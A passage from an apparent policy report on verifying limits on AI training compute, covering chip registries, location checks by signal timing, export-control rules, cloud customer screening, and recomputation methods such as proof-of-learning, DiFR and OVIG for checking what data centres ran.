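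Training compute can also understate what a model can do when a developer uses distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Epoch AI reports that an early example, DistilBERT, a small version of Google's language model BERT, kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with only 3 percent of the compute used to train the original. If a regulator counts only the student's own training, the total leaves out most of the compute behind its abilities.

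EU guidelines address part of this problem by counting a smaller variant as a general-purpose model if the larger model it came from counted as one (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). This determines whether the basic rules apply, but not whether the variant meets the systemic-risk threshold. To enforce any rule on distillation, a verifier would also have to know where the student model's training data came from, which it could not learn by counting chips.

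Training can also be split across several sites. The total arithmetic stays about the same, so the threshold still applies, but the verifier must find and add up all the parts. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy publication, describes this as a problem of accounting and attribution when the parts belong to different companies or countries. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, monitoring smaller clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfer patterns. All of these would make verification more intrusive.

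### Can better rules repair the threshold?

The most direct fix is to lower the threshold as methods improve. Article 51 already requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. In a study for the Commission, included in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose regular reviews, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups.

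Regulators would have to lower the threshold a long way as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability drops 10-fold a year, a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would have to fall to 10<sup>23</sup> after three years. 29 H100s, or about four servers, could do that much computing in 100 days. If the compute needed drops only 3-fold a year, the threshold would have to be 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which would take about 1,070 H100s the same time. Regulators would have to choose between these figures on poor evidence, and the lower one would cover a large number of universities and ordinary companies. Lowering the threshold would also only delay the problem. Barnett expects compute-based rules to become unworkable at some point if progress continues, for example once a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

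Lawmakers could instead define the threshold by what a model can do. The EU partly does this already. A model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is only presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer can contest this with evidence about the model's capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk. Another study for the Commission, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, proposes a way to measure a model's reach, because some risks, such as those from biased answers, grow with the number of people who use the model.

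These criteria are closer to what lawmakers care about, but a regulator can apply them only once there is a model to test or users to count. A capability threshold is also only as reliable as the evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do) used to apply it. Compute probably works best as a trigger for testing, with the test results determining which duties apply.

The third repair is to regulate companies instead of models. California does this in part, by placing the law's heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). But a company is a frontier developer only if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup>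 operations, so the law does not cover a rich company whose models all stay below that threshold.

A rule based only on a company's revenue or research spending would also cover its distilled models and heavy use of inference, and auditors already know how to check accounts. But it could miss a capable start-up with hardly any sales. It would also be of little use in a treaty between rival states, because a military laboratory has no revenue and its budget is usually secret.

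### Could anyone verify a limit on algorithms?

Better algorithms make computing thresholds less effective, because developers can reach the same capability with less computing. An agreement could therefore try to restrict the algorithms themselves. Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI progress for more than a few months.

Harack and colleagues consider the narrower task of checking the algorithm that a developer says it used. This is still hard, because states may not want foreign assessors to read such valuable code, and a developer could hide a breach in it. Automated tools could look for obvious problems, but Harack and colleagues are unsure whether that would be enough.

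The checks can also reveal secrets. A verifier that tests whether the code uses a particular technique learns something about how the prover trains its models. The prover could refuse the test unless it can see exactly what the test looks for, but seeing this would make it easier for the prover to cheat. Harack and colleagues expect the two sides to negotiate over each check and say the outcome is unclear.

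They offer several ideas as starting points, including these:

- **A registry.** The developer registers a hash of its code, which is a short fingerprint that commits it to the code without revealing it. A domestic regulator reads the full code and publishes a judgement on whether it complies.
- **Escrow.** The developer must publish registered code after a few years, or sooner if it wants to train a very large model. Anyone can then compare the published code with the hash.
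- **Small trial runs.** The verifier has the secret algorithm train small models on known data and estimates how much better it would do with more compute.

A registry would be useful within one country. Between rival countries, it depends on each side trusting the other's regulator, although a regulator caught approving a forbidden algorithm would lose credibility. Escrow could expose a false declaration, but perhaps only years after the model came into use.

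Small trial runs could mislead the verifier, because some algorithms gain much more from scale than others. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. Epoch AI reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Extending the trend to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000, but that number is very uncertain because the experiments stopped at 10<sup>18</sup>. Even so, the measured results show that a test at one size can be a poor guide to a run only 30 times larger.

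All three ideas deal with algorithms that a developer has declared. It is harder to prove that a state has no better secret algorithm, because an algorithm may be a few pages of code or an idea in a researcher's head, and inspectors have nothing to count. Barnett suggests tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly. There are few of them, so a government might struggle to recruit them unnoticed for a secret programme. But a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres would probably keep them out of its classified research too. Tracking researchers would also achieve much less once AI systems could do the research.

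Limiting compute might slow algorithmic progress without anyone inspecting the algorithms. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team found that the largest past algorithmic advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the importance of scale as moderate evidence that restricting algorithms without restricting compute would not work. A cap on chips would probably do less to slow improvements in training data. Ho thinks better data is the more likely reason that models improved in the year before February 2026, when training compute grew little.

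## Can outsiders find and count AI chips?

A cap on chips works only if somebody knows where all the chips are, including any at undeclared sites. An outsider can try to find them by following chips from the factory or by looking for the buildings that house them.

### From the factory to the data centre

The factory is the best place to count AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures and packages most of Nvidia's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, so one firm's records cover much of the world's supply. US export law already applies at this stage. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, set out extra checks for companies that make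 chips to other firms' designs and for those that package and test them.

The next record is the export licence. Until November 2026, exporters needed one to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, or to supply them anywhere to a company with its headquarters in China or certain other states, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). BIS learns from the application who is buying the chips and where they are meant to go. But the chips can later be moved elsewhere, and Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where they end up.

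Sales records can also fail to identify the final user, because many chips are inside servers that companies such as Dell and Super Micro build and sell. US authorities have secretly put location trackers in some shipments that they thought smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These trackers help investigators follow a shipment, but not a chip over its working life.

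A manufacturer can inspect the sites where its chips are running, and Nvidia says it checks customers' sites after shipment. Governments can also question the operators. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their power use and their imports of GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common AI chips), according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

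Chips are hardest to trace when an owner resells them, because the manufacturer may not learn of the sale. Records are much better when the owner rents the chips out, since a cloud provider has to record each customer's computing use to bill for it.

### How many chips have slipped through?

Smuggling to China gives a rough idea of how well these records work. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls it indisputable that AI chips are reaching unauthorised countries, but says nobody knows exactly how many.

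Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* quotes an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024. That would be about 10 percent of the country's training capacity, and higher estimates put the share at 40 percent. According to Tom's Hardware, Epoch AI has estimated that around a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it, comes from smuggled chips. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports that an Nvidia spokesperson put the diversion found in recent court cases at less than half of one percent. That figure is a minimum, because court cases cover only what investigators discovered and prosecutors chose to pursue.

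These differences are large enough to matter for a treaty. If the 140,000 chips were all H100s working together, they could do 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about three weeks. They are probably scattered among many buyers, but an inspectorate whose chip count was off by that much could still miss several forbidden training runs at once.

A manufacturer's own count needs checking too. In autumn 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the company's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer under investigation over suspected chip diversion. He said Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*, Bloomberg later found evidence of restricted Nvidia chips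 in a Chinese data centre linked to a former Megaspeed executive. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the data centre's link to the former executive does not show how the chips got there. On 1 December Huang conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

### What a chip registry would need

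A registry would combine these scattered records. Each chip would get an entry at the factory with its serial number, model, owner and intended location, and the entry would change whenever somebody sold, moved or scrapped the chip. CSET recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however many times it changes hands. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. Without it, the duty to report would pass to each new owner, including those with the most reason to misreport.

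Manufacturers would have to report how many working chips each production run yielded, so that the registry's total could be compared with the factory's. They would also have to provide sales records and give each chip an electronically verifiable identity, because a serial number on a label is easy to misreport. In an older method, employees watched a production run and followed every sealed crate to its destination, which Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes as expensive and prone to abuse.

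A registry that tracks 99 percent of AI chips could still miss enough of them for a forbidden run. If manufacturers ship 4 million chips a year, about as many as Nvidia shipped in 2023, losing track of 1 percent would leave 40,000 unaccounted for. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. Investigators would at least have the serial numbers of the missing chips, whereas nuclear inspectors with 3 kg of plutonium unaccounted for cannot tell which 3 kg is missing.

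A new registry would also start with a gap, because millions of chips are already in use. Owners could register these, but inspectors could check the registrations against a complete factory list only if manufacturers had kept one. American export law also gives BIS little authority over chips that Chinese companies design and make in China. That may be acceptable for enforcing export controls, but a treaty between the United States and China would need production records from both countries.

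### Locating a chip by timing its replies

A registry lists where each chip should be, and a signal can test whether it is there. A trusted server at a known place, often called a landmark, sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, which identifies the chip, and the server measures how long the reply took.

No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

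maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling out and back. Light covers about 300,000 km a second, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. The chip is usually much closer, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely run straight, and network equipment adds delays.

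The reply time needed to rule out a country depends on how far the server is from that country's border. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore would rule out China. Hanoi is about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply in under a millisecond. Using several servers narrows the area where the chip could be, since it must be within range of all of them.

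The test is better at confirming that chips are where their owners say than at finding chips that are elsewhere. A fast reply is good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one could come from a distant chip or from a nearby chip on a congested network. A chip that doesn't reply may be broken, switched off or somewhere it should not be.

In practice, location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to a CSET figure in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish most countries but not two data centres in the same city. Voltgrid News also reports that a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

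Opinion on the method has become more cautious. In 2024, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found that a version using only software looked feasible and relatively cheap. CSET still ranks timed signals, backed by physical inspections, above the other options, including video inspections. But it calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and argues that people have paid too little attention to the weaknesses. It sees the main benefits as leads for investigators and higher costs for smugglers. That is a sensible standard for export controls, where catching some smugglers is useful, but a treaty partner worried about one secret training run would need more.

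### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, introduced in December 2025, already does part of this. Customers install the program on their servers. It reads data about the chips without changing anything and sends the data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). An Nvidia official said before the launch that the software would estimate location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, as TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported. The software supports chips from the Hopper generation (which includes the H100) onwards, but only the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips can also send signed statements about their identity and configuration.

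The software began as an optional tool for managing data centres. In early November 2026 Nvidia reportedly made it a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in Southeast Asia. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for all "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is about 2.5 percent of the number it shipped in 2023 alone. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or what happens to a company that refuses.

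Nvidia runs the service, so a verifier would rely on a company that profits from selling the chips. CSET recommends that an independent, BIS-certified body operate the servers to avoid this conflict of interest.

The US Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips. That mechanism could be timed signals, on-site audits or statements by companies, so the act would not necessarily require location software.

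Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the audits need only be "periodic". Random or short-notice visits, like those nuclear inspectors make, would be harder to prepare for. The criticism is fair, although the Act's text would let the department choose a stricter schedule.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the act, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, but Nvidia's own software makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

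By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for the last half century.

### Who is renting the chips?

A company in Shanghai can use chips in Malaysia through a cloud provider without importing any. A location check would find every chip where it should be, so only the provider's records would show who was using them.

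Providers already collect much of what a verifier would want. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the type of chips a customer uses, how many hours it uses them, how they are connected and how much power they draw. Customer checks modelled on those of banks would add the customer's identity, its ultimate owners and what it wants the computing for.

Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which a provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. If the threshold were 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which takes about 70 million hours of H100 time, a warning at half the threshold would come after about 35 million hours. A provider can count only the hours on its own machines, so somebody would have to combine the records of different providers. The combined records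 would still leave out companies that own their chips.

The United States made customer checks part of its export controls on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will give companies based in China or other restricted countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s.

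At that size, a customer would need more than ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so the rule covers firms much smaller than a frontier developer. It counts the combined capacity of linked data centres and can apply to chips already installed. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, according to The Vanguard USA. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what people see on social media. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies.

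Much of the checking falls to private companies. BIS expects the exporter to keep records of how the data centre screens its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the matter before going ahead, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). These records link chips to their users in countries where BIS has no general right to inspect, but their accuracy depends on what customers say about their ownership.

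The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its export regulations and had supported a bill to extend its powers. The House passed that bill in January 2026, but it stalled in the Senate, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* notes. BIS now maintains that a rule from October 2023 already prohibited such rentals. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes this as surprising, since companies had built data centres across Southeast Asia on the understanding that the rentals were allowed.

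### What outsiders can see without cooperation

All these records depend on somebody supplying them. To find an undeclared site, a state would use its own monitoring tools, such as satellites (called "national technical means" in arms-control treaties). It could also use public records and spies.

A large data centre is hard to hide. A 40-megawatt site needs a 40-megawatt power supply, and it needs a lot of cooling equipment because nearly all the electricity its chips use turns into heat. Satellites can photograph the construction work, power lines and cooling units, and infrared cameras can detect the heat. Small projects are harder to detect. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, which would not stand out in a town.

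Steelworks, ordinary cloud services and weather simulations also use power and give off heat. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would misidentify other work as AI training. Such errors could overwhelm an inspectorate. Suppose a country has 2,000 large industrial sites and two are secret AI data centres. A method that catches half of the secret sites and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others would produce about 40 false leads for each real one.

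Contracts and trade records can narrow the search. In April 2026 Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia ended its contract and reassigned 68.4 megawatts of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. At about 2 kilowatts per Blackwell chip, that could power roughly 34,000 chips, although the contract would not show how many were there. The American nonprofit C4ADS searched trade records from 2022 to 2025 and identified $13.4 million of Nvidia chips moving through Southeast Asia. It counted only shipments that named the chips, so this is a tiny part of what investigators suspect.

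Outsiders can also find some chips online. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 4,724 Nvidia GPUs through monitoring pages that operators had left open to the public at internet addresses in China. The GPUs included 32 B300s, an advanced model under strict export licensing. Lava warned that an internet address does not prove where hardware is, and that the finding did not establish any breach of export law, according to The Vanguard USA.

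People who work with the chips may know more than satellite images can show. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected when their information leads to a successful chip-export case, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill then went to the House.

Outsiders have not fully mapped even the data centres that nobody is hiding. Epoch AI estimates data centres' power partly from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. When it launched its public database of the largest AI data centres in November 2025, it estimated that the database covered about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power. The figure is low partly because Epoch AI began with a small number of very large American sites. Intelligence agencies presumably know of far more sites, but they rarely publish estimates of how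 much they miss.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification and treat satellite images and public information only as supplements. National intelligence is one of the six, but its effectiveness is unclear, and other countries have difficulty checking it. An agency that finds a hidden data centre may be unable to persuade other treaty members without revealing its methods.

### Adding the clues together

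As with checks inside a data centre, several weak search methods can make a strong one if they are independent. If their chances of detection are p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and p<sub>3</sub>, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)(1 − p<sub>3</sub>)

If three methods each find 40 percent of hidden sites, and their misses are independent, together they find about 78 percent (1 − 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

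Detection methods are seldom independent in practice, because a site that is hard to find in one way is often hard to find in others. A small data centre needs less power, gives off less heat, buys fewer chips and employs fewer people who might talk. Suppose there are three methods, and each finds 70 percent of the half of hidden sites that are easy to find and 10 percent of the half that are hard to find. Each method finds 40 percent of all hidden sites on average. Together, the three find 97 percent of the easy sites and 27 percent of the hard ones, or about 62 percent overall. A state that plans to cheat would presumably build sites that are hard to find, so the verifier should plan on finding only 27 percent of them.

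A method with a 20 percent chance per year of finding a hidden site has only about a 6 percent chance of finding it during a 100-day training run. The months of construction beforehand give a verifier more opportunities to find the site, and the verifier might learn from a registry that chips had gone missing before anyone switched them on. This is the best reason to track chips and search for buildings at the same time, since the two methods rely on largely different evidence.

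### What the chips are doing

Even if the verifier had found every chip in the world, it would not know what the chips were computing. As Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out, a GPU in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

The developer in the example rule declared 20,000 chips and one training run of 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the chips are H100s, that run would take them about 87 days. They could do about 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a full year, so the declared run accounts for less than a quarter of their capacity. The chip count would be the same whether the chips were used for the rest of the year to answer customers' questions or to train a second model above the limit.

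## Can outside devices and repeated computation show what a data centre ran?

A verifier can check the example developer's declared training run by having the developer repeat small parts of it. To find out what the chips ran during the rest of the year, the verifier can record the data entering and leaving the site and measure the chips' power use.

### Repeating a sample of the work

Running part of a declared workload again, to see whether the same result comes out, is known as recomputation. Most proposals for it follow the same steps:

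1. While the chips are working, the prover saves records of each job, including the model, the input data, the settings and the results. It gives the verifier a hash of each record.
2. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
3. The prover takes the matching records to a secure facility that both sides trust. A computer there hashes the records again to confirm that nobody has changed them.
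4. The facility repeats that piece of work and compares the new result with the recorded one.
5. The verifier learns whether the results matched, but does not see the records.

The prover has to hand over the hashes before it knows which records the verifier will pick. If it altered a record afterwards, the hash would no longer match.

The facility is the difficult part, because the prover needs to be sure that its code, data and weights cannot leak, and the verifier needs to be sure that the prover has not rigged the computers. The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would meet both needs, and one of their schemes pairs it with simple, single-purpose monitoring devices in the data centres under inspection.

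*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper for MIRI, proposes a system that doesn't need computers that both sides trust. Each side supplies its own machines, both sets repeat the work, and the two sides compare the results. If the prover had rigged its machines, the verifier's machines should give a different answer. According to a forum version of the paper, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, both sides would have to trust only some analog components that they can inspect.

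### From ownership disputes to arms control

Jia and colleagues first proposed recomputing training, in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), as a way to prove who had trained a model. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, known as checkpoints, and records which data it used between them. Someone who had stolen only the finished weights would not have these records. A verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, starts from the earlier one, trains on the recorded data and checks whether the weights end up close to the later one. If a run has 100 segments between checkpoints, repeating five of them takes about 5 percent of the original computing.

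*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) turned this into a method for enforcing rules on large training runs. Each AI chip would copy the weights in its memory at random times and store a hash of the copy for inspectors to find. For every copy, the developer would have to produce a "training transcript" containing the settings, the data in order and the checkpoints that led to it. A single chip holds millions or billions of weights, so a different training run would almost never produce the same ones by chance. The verifier could learn from a genuine transcript how much compute the run used and what data went into it. The facility could also test the resulting model.

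Inspectors would need to check only a small share of chips. Shavit calculates that if a company owns 100,000 H100s, inspecting about 60 of them a year gives a 90 percent chance of catching a forbidden run of 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP within 30 days of its end. Smaller runs are harder to find because they use fewer chips. To catch a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP among 10 million chips worldwide, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

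These figures assume that nobody can produce a convincing false transcript, a problem Shavit left open. Researchers had already found ways to fool the 2021 method. A treaty makes the problem harder, because the prover knows the true history of its model and may be willing to spend more on deception than on training. Shavit suggests that developers commit to their data and settings before training and start every run from random weights that the verifier can regenerate. The verifier could also keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does.

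### How many records must a verifier check?

If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prover who misreports one record in a thousand. Each check has a 99.9 percent chance of missing the misreporting. The chance that 3,200 checks all miss it is about 4 percent, so the verifier has about a 96 percent chance of catching the prover.

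The total number of records does not appear in the formula, because each random pick has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of landing on a false record whether the prover has a million records or a trillion. For the same reason, an opinion poll of a large country does not need a bigger sample than a poll of a small one.

The method therefore works well against large violations. A second training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would use about 40 percent of what the example developer's chips can do in a year. If the developer disguised it as other work, and each record covered the same amount of computing, ten random checks would have a more than 99 percent chance of finding part of it. Sampling is almost useless for finding a single forbidden query among a billion, because the verifier would need about 3 billion checks for a 95 percent chance of success.

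The formula assumes that the prover cannot predict or influence which records the verifier picks. It also assumes that a false record always fails when the facility repeats the work. If only half of them fail, the verifier needs about twice as many checks. Finally, it assumes that the records cover everything the chips did, which recomputation alone cannot guarantee because the verifier cannot pick a record that the prover never made.

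### Why repeating a computation can give a different answer

Computers round after each step of a calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and the same happens when it adds another 0.4. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

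AI chips add billions of numbers in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the chip is handling. A different order can slightly change the result, which can change the word a model picks and so the words after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large language model produced 80 different outputs when researchers gave it the same input 1,000 times and set it always to choose the most likely next token. Small differences also build up during training, so two honest repetitions of the same run gradually diverge.

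A verifier therefore has to decide how much difference to tolerate. It can run the same job honestly on every kind of equipment it accepts, measure how much the results vary, and set the limit just outside that range. A tight limit produces false alarms, while a loose one makes cheating easier to hide. Accepting more kinds of equipment usually means a looser limit.

Software that fixes the order of the additions can eliminate the variation on identical equipment. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek released such software in 2026 for a production model, apparently with little loss of speed. If other developers adopt it, a verifier with the same equipment could require an exact match.

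### Results for inference

DiFR is a method for checking answers that a model has already given. To choose a token, a language model gives each candidate a score, adds some random noise so that its answers vary, and picks the candidate with the highest total. The noise comes from a starting number called a seed. A verifier with the same model and seed can work out which token the model should have picked:

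divergence = total for the verifier's token − total for the recorded token

If the two tokens are the same, the divergence is zero. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. The verifier averages the divergence over many tokens and compares it with the range for honest runs. Checking an answer is faster than producing it, often three to five times as fast, because the verifier already has the whole text and can process all the tokens together.

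The team tested DiFR on three open models with 8 billion to 30 billion parameters, collecting about a million tokens for each of nine set-ups per model. In one set-up, they rounded the model's weights to 4 bits, which makes a model cheaper to run but changes its answers. After 300 tokens, DiFR distinguished these runs from honest ones with a score above 0.999, where 1 is perfect. A subtler change, rounding the model's working memory to 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

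A second version of the method compares compressed copies of the model's internal calculations and needed only two tokens to detect the 4-bit rounding. However, it has a serious gap, because it shows only that the right model processed the text, not that the model wrote it.

Mixed equipment made small changes harder to find. When the verifier used the same chips and software as the prover, the standard score could reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness of the largest model's answers. It no longer could when the team accepted honest runs on both Nvidia's A100 and its newer H200. A treaty facility would therefore work best if it had a few of every type of chip the other side uses, or software that imitates those chips exactly.

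Cloud companies and their customers have their own reasons to want to check what a data centre ran. Anthropic disclosed that a bug in its service had gone undetected for weeks, sometimes causing its model to put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A method that catches such bugs could be in wide use before any treaty requires it.

### Results for training

Training is harder to check, because errors accumulate over many steps and a full set of checkpoints takes a lot of storage. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, June 2026) tackles both problems for customers who pay another company to adapt an existing model. The company commits to its records, and a committee then repeats randomly chosen stretches of the training.

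The committee compares gradients, the adjustments that each training step calculates for the weights. Proof-of-learning compares the weights, but Su and colleagues found that later steps in the calculation can reduce the signs of cheating before the weights are updated. They measured how much gradients differed between honest runs on ten GPUs and treated any larger difference as a breach.

None of the attempted attacks succeeded, not even one by an attacker who knew the rules of the check and stayed within the permitted range. Proof-of-learning and two other verification methods each failed in at least one setting. On one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, saving evidence every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut storage almost 2,000-fold. The checks added 14.3 percent to the computing needed for training, not counting the initial measurements. A worried customer may accept that, but Shavit notes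 that developers would accept an overhead of 1 percent much more readily than one of 20 percent.

Even a low error rate produces false alarms over thousands of checks. When Su and colleagues reused their limit with different data, settings and chips, it wrongly rejected honest work 0.055 percent of the time on average and 1.1 percent at worst. At those rates, an honest developer facing 3,200 checks would get about two false alarms on average and about 35 at worst. A treaty body would need to investigate a failed check further before accusing anyone.

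OVIG would also need changes before rival states could use it. It assumes that most committee members are honest, but two states that distrust each other cannot form an honest majority. The penalty for cheating is the loss of a deposit, which would hardly deter either state. OVIG also does not keep the data private in a dispute.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address the privacy problem in *Trusting What You Cannot See*. They divide training into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few steps, and the provider commits to the numbers that pass from one block to the next. A protected area of an ordinary processor can then repeat a single block without loading the whole model, and the customer learns only the result. Checking therefore needs less equipment, but the customer has to trust the protected processor.

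### Recording everything that enters and leaves

In Shavit's plan, the chips record their own activity, but the prover holds the chips and may be able to tamper with them. Newer designs instead use network taps to record the traffic on the cables. Cankaya writes in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that researchers have mostly agreed on the outline of a first system. It would combine monitoring devices added to existing data centres with a checking facility that lets very little information out.

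Cankaya and colleagues' *Fingerprinting* paper, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes such a device in detail. Their "Secure Gateway Device" sits on the connections between a data centre and the outside world, so every request, answer and file must pass through it. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The prover could hide messages in the timing of the data packets or in the parts of their headers that a sender can choose freely, so the device evens out the timing and overwrites those parts.

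The device needs no processor that both sides trust. A passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fibre, gives the prover a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the prover can confirm that only correct hashes are leaving. Another splitter lets the verifier check that the prover's equipment has not altered the hashes. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two so that neither side can control the result.

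The two sides must also agree how much data each hash covers. If every packet had its own hash, the verifier would have to store an enormous number of them, and could guess the contents of very short messages by hashing all the likely ones. But the facility would have to repeat a month's work to check a hash that covered a month of data. The paper recommends including at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many packets together.

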